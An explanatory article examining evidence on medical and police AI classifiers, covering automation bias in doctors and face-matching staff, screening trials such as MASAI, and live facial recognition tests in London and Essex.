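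London's comparison with medicines is weaker for police stops. A patient takes lithium in the hope of feeling better and can normally refuse it, but a man stopped after an alert gains nothing from the stop and may not be free to walk away. Reliability still matters, because an officer has good reason to look more closely if 99.5% of a force's alerts are correct. But an innocent man can't use that record to show that his alert is one of the other 0.5%.

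An explanation of the network might not help the man who was stopped much. A saliency map could highlight his eyes and nose whether he was the wanted man or just looked like him. But the officer can check the match by comparing his face with the listed photograph, whereas a doctor can't check a predicted risk of death this way. If she compares them carefully, she bases the decision to continue the stop on something both of them can examine, rather than on the classifier's alert alone. Whatever the law entitles him to, the man needs to see the photograph, learn why police want the person in it, and have someone there who can check his identity and let him go.

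## Experiments on the people who check the output

Hospitals and police forces both respond to worries about error by saying that the software only advises and a trained person decides. That protects patients and passers-by only if the person notices when the software is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people incorrect output and counting how often they accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it.

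### Doctors given wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the readers rated correctly:

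| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong on more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions. Part of each gap may exist because correct suggestions made readers more accurate than they would have been alone.

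*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without AI. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the software wrongly marked an aneurysm on the same scans. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times, though each group was small.

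Some of the harm from wrong advice has little to do with machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy whichever label it carried. Software can still do more damage than a mistaken colleague, because it can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

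*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%, a more realistic error rate for a clinic than 30%. In 93 of the 120, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis. The unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong in 81 of those 93, but it had been right in the other 12. At most 39 of the 120 unassisted diagnoses can have been right, so the pathologists lost at least 31% (12 of 39) of the correct diagnoses that the software contradicted. Few patients would be affected, but only because the software was rarely wrong.

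Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. The doctors randomly assigned to receive advice with serious errors inserted scored significantly lower.

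### Correct advice that doctors ignore

Doctors also reject good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources, so the doctors with access to it did not use most of what it could have added. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), GPT-4 did raise doctors' scores in a later trial on decisions about patient care, though they took longer.

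*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how often 46 doctors rejected a language model's correct answers and how often they gave in to its wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% without the model to 82.6% with it. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Each mistake therefore occurred in a little over a third of the cases where it was possible.

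Making doctors more suspicious of the software would lead them to accept fewer of its mistakes but reject more of its correct results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians whose trust fell sharply after they saw the software make a mistake, even though it was performing as well as they should have expected. A hospital that teaches caution by showing staff the software's worst errors could lead them to dismiss its correct alerts.

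### Explanations and citations

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice a model's bad reasoning if they could see it. They gave clinicians descriptions of patients together with advice from a systematically biased model. *AI Consilium* reports that the advice lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and that adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

Explanations may add little even when the software is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from the map was too small to distinguish from chance.

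An explanation can also persuade a doctor to accept a wrong answer. In the study of 46 doctors, a supporting citation raised the share of correct advice they adopted from 34% to 77%, but cut the share of wrong advice they resisted from 92% to 35%. On those figures, citations would improve overall accuracy only if, when the two disagreed, the model was right at least four times for every three times the doctor was right. The answers with citations may have concerned different kinds of question from those without, which could explain part of the effect.

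### Whether doctors lose the skill

A doctor who relies on software for months may become worse at the task it helps with, and so worse at checking it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced software that marks polyps on the video during a colonoscopy, and switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

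This observational study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients differed between the two periods. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was slightly younger. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The doctors might have kept their skill but looked less carefully when the software was off.

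A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, this final rate was about the same as the initial one.

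For the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, the confidence interval for the change in odds runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, which excludes a drop as large as the Polish one. But this trial wasn't randomised either. It also used different software and counted polyps by size instead of confirming adenomas under a microscope. The Polish doctors were still alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so both results could be right if alternating causes the harm.

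### Matching the faces of strangers

Doctors start with a skill they can lose, but most people who check face matches may never have been very good at it. People recognise friends easily, even in poor photographs, and tend not to realise how bad they are at comparing strangers' faces.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney passport office. Students approached 30 officers with cards that brought up either their own photograph or someone else's. The officers rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones. The task was easier than the real one because the photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had only 17 people of each sex to choose lookalikes from.

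In a second test, with pairs of photographs, the officers were no more accurate overall than students. Length of service made no difference in any of the tests, probably because officers seldom learn whether they were right. But individual scores ranged from below 70% to 100% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing staff by testing them.

### Lists of lookalikes

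A retrospective search is harder for the operator, who has to find one person among several whom the software has selected for looking like that person. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues reproduced this task with software from Cognitec, which also supplies the British police search. The software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the person, and participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or say that it wasn't there.

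Passport staff who reviewed such lists as part of their job were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained people 47.6%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in detail for much of their working day, scored 69.1%. They missed the right person as often as everyone else, but picked a wrong one less often.

Ageing explains some of the errors, since the photographs of adults were nearly ten years apart on average, but it can't explain the errors on lists that didn't contain the person. White and colleagues conclude that using the software to search enormous databases makes the operator's job harder, because a larger database contains closer lookalikes.

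### Scores on the screen

Police software may also show a similarity score for each face. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 members of the public to compare a robber's face with three candidates, who had been randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidate with 98 as more similar to the robber (4.21) than the candidate with 84 (3.20). However, the scores did not affect whom they identified, as they chose the candidate with each score about a third of the time.

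Of the 149 participants, 110 identified someone, although the researchers had chosen all three candidates as innocent lookalikes. In a second task, participants most often picked whichever man had supposedly committed similar crimes before, a detail the researchers had assigned at random. The participants were untrained people recruited online, and only 21 made fewer than two errors on an attention check.

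Stewart and Kukucka describe stronger evidence from an experiment on professional fingerprint examiners. Researchers shuffled the software's list of prints before giving it to the examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

### Changing how people check

One way to protect a doctor's judgement is to have her record it before she sees the AI result. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that hospitals keep her first decision, the AI result and her final decision, so that they can count how often the software led her to change a right answer to a wrong one. These records reveal bias towards the AI result but don't necessarily prevent it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and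 then reassessed them with AI output. Some changed a rating because the software had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many did so because they trusted the software more than themselves.

With faces, the equivalent is to remove the scores and shuffle the list, as some fingerprint examiners advocate. Telling operators to ignore the scores seems a poor substitute. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) imitated the Italian police system, which returns 50 candidates with similarity percentages. Among 180 untrained participants, neither the percentages nor an instruction to disregard them had a significant overall effect on accuracy. When the faces appeared one at a time and the right one was absent, 24% of people who saw no percentages picked someone, compared with 52% of those who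 saw percentages but were told to ignore them. Each group had only 20 people, so the difference could be due to chance. The layout mattered more, as showing many faces at once cut false identifications to 28%, from about 40% with the other layouts.

Another proposal is to show the software's uncertainty. DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which doctors see ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Such a signal can help only to the extent that the software is less confident when it is wrong. In the chest X-ray networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested, confidence only weakly indicated which flags were correct, so many wrong flags would still have looked trustworthy.

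A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. Suppose two passport officers each accept 14% of false photographs and reject 6% of genuine ones, and an application passes only if both accept it. If their errors were independent, 2% of the false photographs would pass, but the office would wrongly stop 12% of genuine applicants. In practice, a good lookalike tends to fool both officers, and a reviewer who knows the first decision may simply agree with it.

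### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these tasks contain far more targets than real work does. Half of the candidate lists in the passport experiment included the person, but by one estimate only 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of women with and without cancer. Stewart and Kukucka's experiment was an exception, because the robbers were never on the list. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the experiments with many targets may overstate how well checkers perform in real work.

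False alerts are rare in live facial recognition. By the Metropolitan Police's own count, an officer who accepted every alert in 2024–25 would have been right 99.5% of the time, so the force's high success rate doesn't show that its officers are good at spotting false alerts.

Workload also affects how well people check the output. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people became worse at noticing impostors under time pressure and over a single long session. Medical experiments that use stored images leave out the work of obtaining them. In one live test, 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The AI did not improve the operators' biopsy recommendations.

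A doctor with a real patient, however, has more information than a vignette provides and more reason to use it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment were almost impossible to tell from those of doctors who hadn't, so the doctors were evidently not copying it. But the trial did not insert errors into the assessments, so it can't show how doctors would have responded to a convincing mistake.

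Participants in an experiment can't be sued or disciplined for a wrong answer. A radiologist who dismisses an alert and misses a cancer may have to defend that decision in court. That risk could make her examine each scan more carefully, or recall women whose alerts she thinks are false.

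## Trials in clinics and public places

A trial in a working clinic or on a real street includes the busy staff, imperfect pictures and rare targets that laboratory experiments leave out. A long enough trial can also show what the software missed. Medical researchers have run such trials with tens of thousands of patients, while most police trials have tested only whether the cameras recognise people.

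### Eye disease and breast cancer

LumineticsCore, the program that checks retinal photographs without a specialist, was called IDx-DR at the time of its main trial. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American sites. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after brief training. For comparison, a specialist centre graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 participants whose results the researchers could analyse, the program had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both figures beat targets set in advance, and the FDA authorised the product in April 2018.

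The trial was stronger evidence than a test on stored images, because ordinary staff photographed ordinary patients. But it measured agreement with experts and did not measure whether patients' eyesight benefited. A patient benefits only if she sees an eye doctor and gets treatment in time, and the trial did not follow anyone that far.

The German study PRAIM was much larger. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) compares results for 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women for more tests. However, the study was not randomized. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each scan. If they tended to use it when something looked suspicious, the AI group would contain more cancers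 however well the software worked. The researchers adjusted for who read each scan and for what the software predicted, but couldn't adjust for everything that might have affected the choice.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided this problem by assigning 105,934 women at random. In one half, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other half, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading. The false-positive rate was no higher, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast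 cancers*.

### Why interval cancers are a better test

A screening programme can find more cancers without helping anyone, because some of them would never have caused symptoms. The last MASAI paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), therefore looked at interval cancers. It defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If software finds dangerous tumours that radiologists would otherwise have missed, there should be fewer interval cancers. Counting these cancers also captures false negatives that a count of alerts leaves out, because they come to light whatever score the software gave.

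HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 82 cancers against 93. This 12% fall could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI method non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly did. AusDoc's headline therefore claims more than the trial established.

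The same caution applies to the results for particular kinds of tumour. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers. AusDoc reports a 27% reduction in interval cancers other than luminal A, a relatively slow-growing type. The 27% reduction is based on 43 cancers against 59, and a difference of that size would not be very surprising even if the two methods were equally good.

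Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI than without it (338 against 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the statistical uncertainty, the reduction would be about 37, or half of the extra detections. Later screening would presumably have found many of the other tumours, and some might never have caused trouble. The next screening round should help to distinguish these two groups, because if AI mostly found tumours early, radiologists should then find fewer in the AI group.

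MASAI showed that hospitals can cut radiologists' reading by almost half, probably without missing many additional dangerous cancers. Sweden, like many countries, is short of radiologists, so this may be worthwhile even if the software saves no lives. But the trial tested version 1.7 of one program, Transpara, and a hospital that installs a later version has to assume that it performs at least as well. The trial also has not measured deaths, which would take many more years.

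### More polyps but no more dangerous ones

A higher detection count can mislead in colonoscopy. Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues (2023), in *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias*, randomly assigned 3,213 people in Spain who had tested positive for blood in their stool to colonoscopies with or without software that marks polyps. Doctors found at least one advanced growth, the kind most likely to be or become cancer, in 34.8% of patients with the software and 34.6% without it. The software helped them find more small growths, but most of those would never become dangerous.

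The participants already had a high risk of advanced growths, and doctors may have looked carefully because of the stool test, so the software might add more in ordinary screening. In 2025, after weighing the trials together, a guideline panel for the medical journal *BMJ* issued a weak recommendation against routine use of the software. It judged that any reduction in cancer was likely to be small and uncertain, while more patients would need repeat colonoscopies because of the extra polyps found.

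### Eight confirmed matches in London

Fussey and Murray observed six of the ten test deployments of live facial recognition that the Metropolitan Police ran between 2016 and 2019 (*Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, 2023). The University of Essex described their study as the first independently funded academic report on a British police force's use of the technology (*New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition*, 2019).

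The software produced 42 matches while observers were present. Operators in the camera van rejected 16 and accepted 26, but officers lost 4 of those people in the crowd. Officers checked the identity of the other 22 and found that 8 were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not.

University of Essex's *Who's watching you?* describes the system as "only correct in 19% of cases". The observers could confirm 19% of the matches, but nobody established the identity of the 20 people whom operators rejected or officers lost, and some of them may have been on the list. It is more worrying that 14 of the 22 matches that led to stops were false, because a trained operator had judged each of them good enough for a stop. Even if all 16 rejected matches were false, the operators caught only 16 of the 30 false matches.

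The force later added some of its own staff to a test list and sent them past the cameras to estimate how many listed people the system missed. It reported in 2020 that the system recognised about 70% of these staff.

Yeung and Li (2025), in *From wild west to responsible AI testing in the wild*, compared the London trials with others in South Wales, Berlin and Nice. Police in Berlin and Nice used volunteers, so they could know who should trigger an alert. The London police were looking for people they wanted to arrest. According to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards*, this led the researchers to question whether the London deployments were really trials. Unlike the volunteers, a passer-by who is wrongly matched has not agreed to take part in an experiment.

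Yeung and Li also object to the conclusions police drew. The force said visible cameras would reassure the public and deter crime, but it provided no evidence that people became less afraid. Computer Weekly reports that they also criticised a 2019 evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory for what they called a "bold statement" that the trials showed LFR would help the force stop dangerous people. Eight confirmed matches can show that the cameras sometimes work, but not whether the same officers would have caught more people by other means.

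### Two tests of the Essex cameras

Essex Police began using live facial recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight in August 2024. It then commissioned two independent tests, which produced very different results at the same threshold.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in July and August 2022. The 401 subjects, the same number as in the laboratory's Cognitec test, had each walked past the cameras about ten times among the ordinary crowd, giving almost 4,000 passes. The laboratory put a good front-facing photograph of each subject, taken the same day, on a watchlist with about 180,000 custody pictures, and ran the Corsight software on the recordings.

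At a threshold of 55, the software recognised the subjects in 89.3% of passes. To measure false alerts, the laboratory ran the video again without the subjects' photographs on the list. There were seven false alerts, which gives an FPIR of 0.17%. The laboratory divided this rate by ten to get the published figure of 0.017%, or 1 in 5,700, which is an estimate for a list of 18,000. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the Essex superintendent who authorises deployments, gives the force's average list as 2,000 people. The same calculation for a list of that length gives a false alert rate of about 1 in 51,000. All of these estimates are rough because only three people caused the seven false alerts.

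In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past working cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford, Essex, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At a threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

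| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 401 | 188 |
| Place | London and Cardiff | Chelmsford |
| Season | Summer, in bright sun | February |
| Video | Recorded, processed later | Live |
| Threshold | 55 | 55 |
| Listed people identified | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| Black subjects' rate compared with White subjects' | 3 points higher | About 10 points higher |

### What could explain the gap

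The threshold was the same in both tests, and too many people were involved for chance to explain a gap of 39 percentage points. The length of the watchlist doesn't explain it either, because length mainly affects false alerts, and the laboratory's very long list would if anything have made its task harder. A different mix of subjects can't explain the gap, since every ethnic and gender group in the laboratory's test had a rate between 86% and 94%.

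The reference photographs are a more likely cause. The laboratory's were taken under controlled lighting on the day of the walk, so nobody had aged, changed hairstyle or grown a beard. If the Cambridge photographs were worse, similarity scores would have been lower. The light probably mattered too. The laboratory's rate ranged from 84% to 93% across five bright summer days, more than chance would explain, and an English street in February is usually much darker.

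The two tests also used different cameras. The 2022 video came from equipment that the London and Cardiff forces had set up for other software. Since the Cambridge test, Essex Police has added wide lenses and raised the minimum width of a face that the software will try to match from 50 to 60 pixels. A live system must also process a crowd as it passes, whereas the laboratory's computer did not have to work in real time.

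Behaviour may also have contributed. The laboratory's subjects were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, though they could wear hats and sunglasses. The Cambridge researchers deliberately studied the effect of things that partly cover the face. Corsight also changed its software in response to the Cambridge results, and neither test compared the old and new versions.

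An ethics committee that advises the force suggested asking both teams to work out the reason together, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The laboratory could settle much of the question by running recordings from the Chelmsford vans. If it got about 50%, the cause would lie in the pictures, and if it got nearly 90%, the cause would lie in the software version or the live processing.

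Until someone does this, the Cambridge figure is the better guide to how the Essex vans performed in early 2025, because it came from the vans. The laboratory's figure is closer to what the software can achieve with good pictures. The police could have less success with real targets than either test found, since the targets' custody photographs may be old and some of them will avoid looking at a marked van.

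After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, the force's staff replayed the video at a threshold of 40 and got nine matches instead of five. Jennings takes this as a sign that the cameras had missed four people on the list, but the evidence is weak. Staff thought the faces matched but could not be sure. The laboratory's results suggest that a threshold of 40 would produce about eight false alerts in a crowd of that size, so some or all of the four may not have been on the list.

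Where to set the threshold depends partly on which figure is used. The scientific adviser who doubted that it was worth lowering the threshold to 51 relied on the laboratory's results. If the system already recognises 89% of people, lowering the threshold would add little. If the vans miss half of the people on the list, a lower threshold might identify many more of them. The Cambridge researchers thought the force could safely lower it, but Essex Police has kept it at 55.

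### Who the cameras recognise and who they confuse

The tests' results on race are closer than headlines suggested. Cambridge found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people, while the laboratory found no statistically significant difference. In the laboratory's test, the system recognised 90.8% of Black subjects and 87.6% of White subjects, which are odds of 9.9 to 1 and 7.1 to 1. If the odds differed by the same ratio in a system that recognised only half of the people on the list, the rates would be about 54% and 46%. That 8-point gap is close to the 10 points that Cambridge found.

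The widest gap in recognition rates that the laboratory found was between Black men, at 94.3%, and White men, at 86.5%. This gap is about three times its standard error, so it would have been statistically significant in a test of those two groups alone. But choosing the two most extreme of six groups after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence. More Black subjects also attended on 28 July, the day with the highest overall recognition rate, which would have widened the gap.

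Better recognition may or may not benefit the person recognised. A missing child is safer if the cameras recognise her. But Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that a Black offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified than others, and that this needs further investigation. If so, equally wanted people would face different chances of arrest depending on their race.

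Jennings says the Cambridge study showed no disparity in false alerts, which flag people the police are not looking for. But Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the study were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were. If everyone were equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. In the laboratory's test at a threshold of 55, two of the three people with false alerts were Black and none were White.

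These numbers are far too small to measure a difference, so "not statistically significant" here mostly means that the test couldn't have detected one. When the laboratory lowered the threshold to 50, false alerts rose to 21 and the difference became significant. Black women then had a false alert rate of 2.67% with the list of 180,000, while White subjects had no false alerts. Under the laboratory's criteria, that threshold is unfair with a list of 18,000 but acceptable with a list of 1,800, because the rate for Black women falls below 1 in 1,000 with the shorter list.

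### Why Essex Police stopped

Essex Police last used the cameras on 26 August 2025 before pausing deployments. The public learned of the pause nearly seven months later, when the Information Commissioner's Office published an audit. The force's documents give two reasons for the pause. Jennings says deployments stopped after three false alerts in nine days, but also lists the pause among the responses to the Cambridge study. Essex Police publicly gives the study as the reason. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes the pause to the audit, but Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* dates the audit to November, after deployments had stopped.

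One of the August errors came from a tiny, poor-quality picture that the system should have rejected, and another scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third, which is harder to dismiss, was a score of 75.46 for a stranger who resembled a missing child whose watchlist photograph was taken from the side. In the laboratory, no false alert scored above 61 in almost 4,000 passes, but the watchlist photographs there all showed the subjects facing the camera. Police searching for a missing child have to use whatever picture the family has.

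The force now rejects watchlist pictures in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. It resumed deployments in April 2026, and Biometric Update, citing a company announcement, reports 57 arrests and no false matches in 353,000 scans. Before the pause, the force had recorded four false alerts in about 2.6 million scans. At that rate, 353,000 scans would produce roughly half a false alert on average, so the absence of false matches is no evidence that the changes worked.

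### The reported finding on crime

Big Brother Watch (2026), which campaigns against LFR, said in a press statement that a Cambridge study had found "no noticeable impact on crime" during or after deployments in Essex. The study appears to be part of the same Cambridge report as the test with actors. Biometric Update says the report combines three studies, one of which examined whether deployments affected crime levels, but it does not give that study's result. Essex Police's public explanation discusses only the accuracy tests. The wording of the crime finding therefore comes from the campaign group, not the researchers.

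If the summary is fair, the finding counts against the claim that a visible camera van strongly deters crime where it stands, but the cameras could still have some effect. Suppose a town centre normally has 20 recorded crimes a day and police bring the van on 20 days. Random variation alone could easily change the expected total of about 400 crimes by 40, so a real fall of 5%, or 20 crimes, would be undetectable. Arresting a burglar in Chelmsford might also prevent burglaries in another town, which a study of crime near the van would not count.

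### Algorithmic cameras at the Paris Olympics

France tried crowd analysis on a much larger scale. A law of May 2023 allowed operators to test software that looked for eight kinds of event on video. The law covered tests at the 2024 Olympics, among others, but prohibited facial recognition. A committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a member of France's highest administrative court, evaluated the experiment. *Le Monde* and Franceinfo reported the committee's findings in January 2025.

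The software was best at detecting people in restricted areas and fairly good at detecting people or vehicles moving in the wrong direction. Both tasks need little more than a line or zone drawn on the picture and a rule about crossing it. The software did both better in metro corridors and stations, where the camera's view changes little, than in open spaces.

Estimates of crowd density were less consistent. The software had trouble counting when too many people were in view. Sudden crowd movements were hard to detect, partly because someone has to decide in advance how many people, moving how fast, should trigger an alert.

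The clearest failure was in detecting abandoned objects. Of the 270 alerts that one transport operator received, 62% were false and only 21 were relevant. The other 80 or so were apparently neither, perhaps because the objects were real but harmless. Up to 38% of the alerts may therefore have been correct, but only 8% were useful to the staff who had to check them. Press accounts of the evaluation describe no comparable success in detecting weapons, fires or people who had fallen.

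The government wanted to continue the experiment anyway, and in March 2025 parliament voted to extend it to 2027 as part of a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April because it had too little connection with the original bill, without ruling on whether the cameras worked or violated privacy. The government then put a new extension, to the end of 2027, into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, which the Senate passed in June 2025.

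### Cancers and arrests

Most medical AI has not had a trial like MASAI. Such trials are possible because a cancer that screening misses usually grows until someone notices it, and researchers can then find the diagnosis in medical records. But if a wanted man walks past a camera without triggering an alert, no record shows that he was there. Tests with volunteers can fill part of this gap, although they measure only how often the software recognises people.

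Arrest counts have the same weakness as counts of detected cancers. Without the camera, officers might have arrested the same man at his home a week later. Essex Police's 120 arrests before the pause included people wanted for robbery and serious sexual offences, so earlier arrests may have prevented harm. The total does not show how often that happened, or what the officers around the van would have achieved on other duties.

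A police force could measure this without the years of waiting that cancer research requires. It could list suitable days and places, choose at random which of them get the camera van, and send the same number of officers without cameras to the rest. It could then compare how many wanted people the officers arrested, how long those people had been at large, and how many innocent people the officers stopped. Neither the London trials nor the two accuracy tests in Essex made that comparison.

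## Counts and observations from routine use

Hospitals and police forces mostly learn how well a classifier works outside trials from their own records of using it. These records cover far more people than most experiments, and they include the badly lit rooms and unusual crowds that testers tend to leave out. But staff usually write down what the software flagged and what they did about it, so errors that produced no alert are much harder to find.

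### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease had done well on stored photographs before Thai nurses began using it. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). The fieldwork took place in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

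Lighting was a particular problem because many clinics had no room dark enough for the pupil to widen, which a good retinal photograph requires. The program did not grade poor images. In the first six months it rejected about a fifth of the 1,838 images it received, and the nurses had to send those patients to a specialist elsewhere.

Accuracy figures based only on gradable images leave out patients whose photographs are too poor to grade. If a program with 90% sensitivity grades 79% of photographs, it detects about 71% of the people with the disease, assuming that poor photographs are equally common among the sick and the healthy. Finding the disease in patients with ungradable photographs depends on their making a second journey for another examination.

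A larger study in the Thai national screening programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients seen between December 2018 and March 2020. The program was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. Retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so the study doesn't show what would happen in a clinic that relied on the software alone. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, says the study left questions open, including whether immediate results have their supposed advantages, such as more patients following up their referrals. In 2024 Google licensed the program to companies in Thailand and India.

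### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Epic, an American company that sells software for electronic patient records, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model uses logistic regression, not a neural network, but like a neural network it was trained on past cases. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

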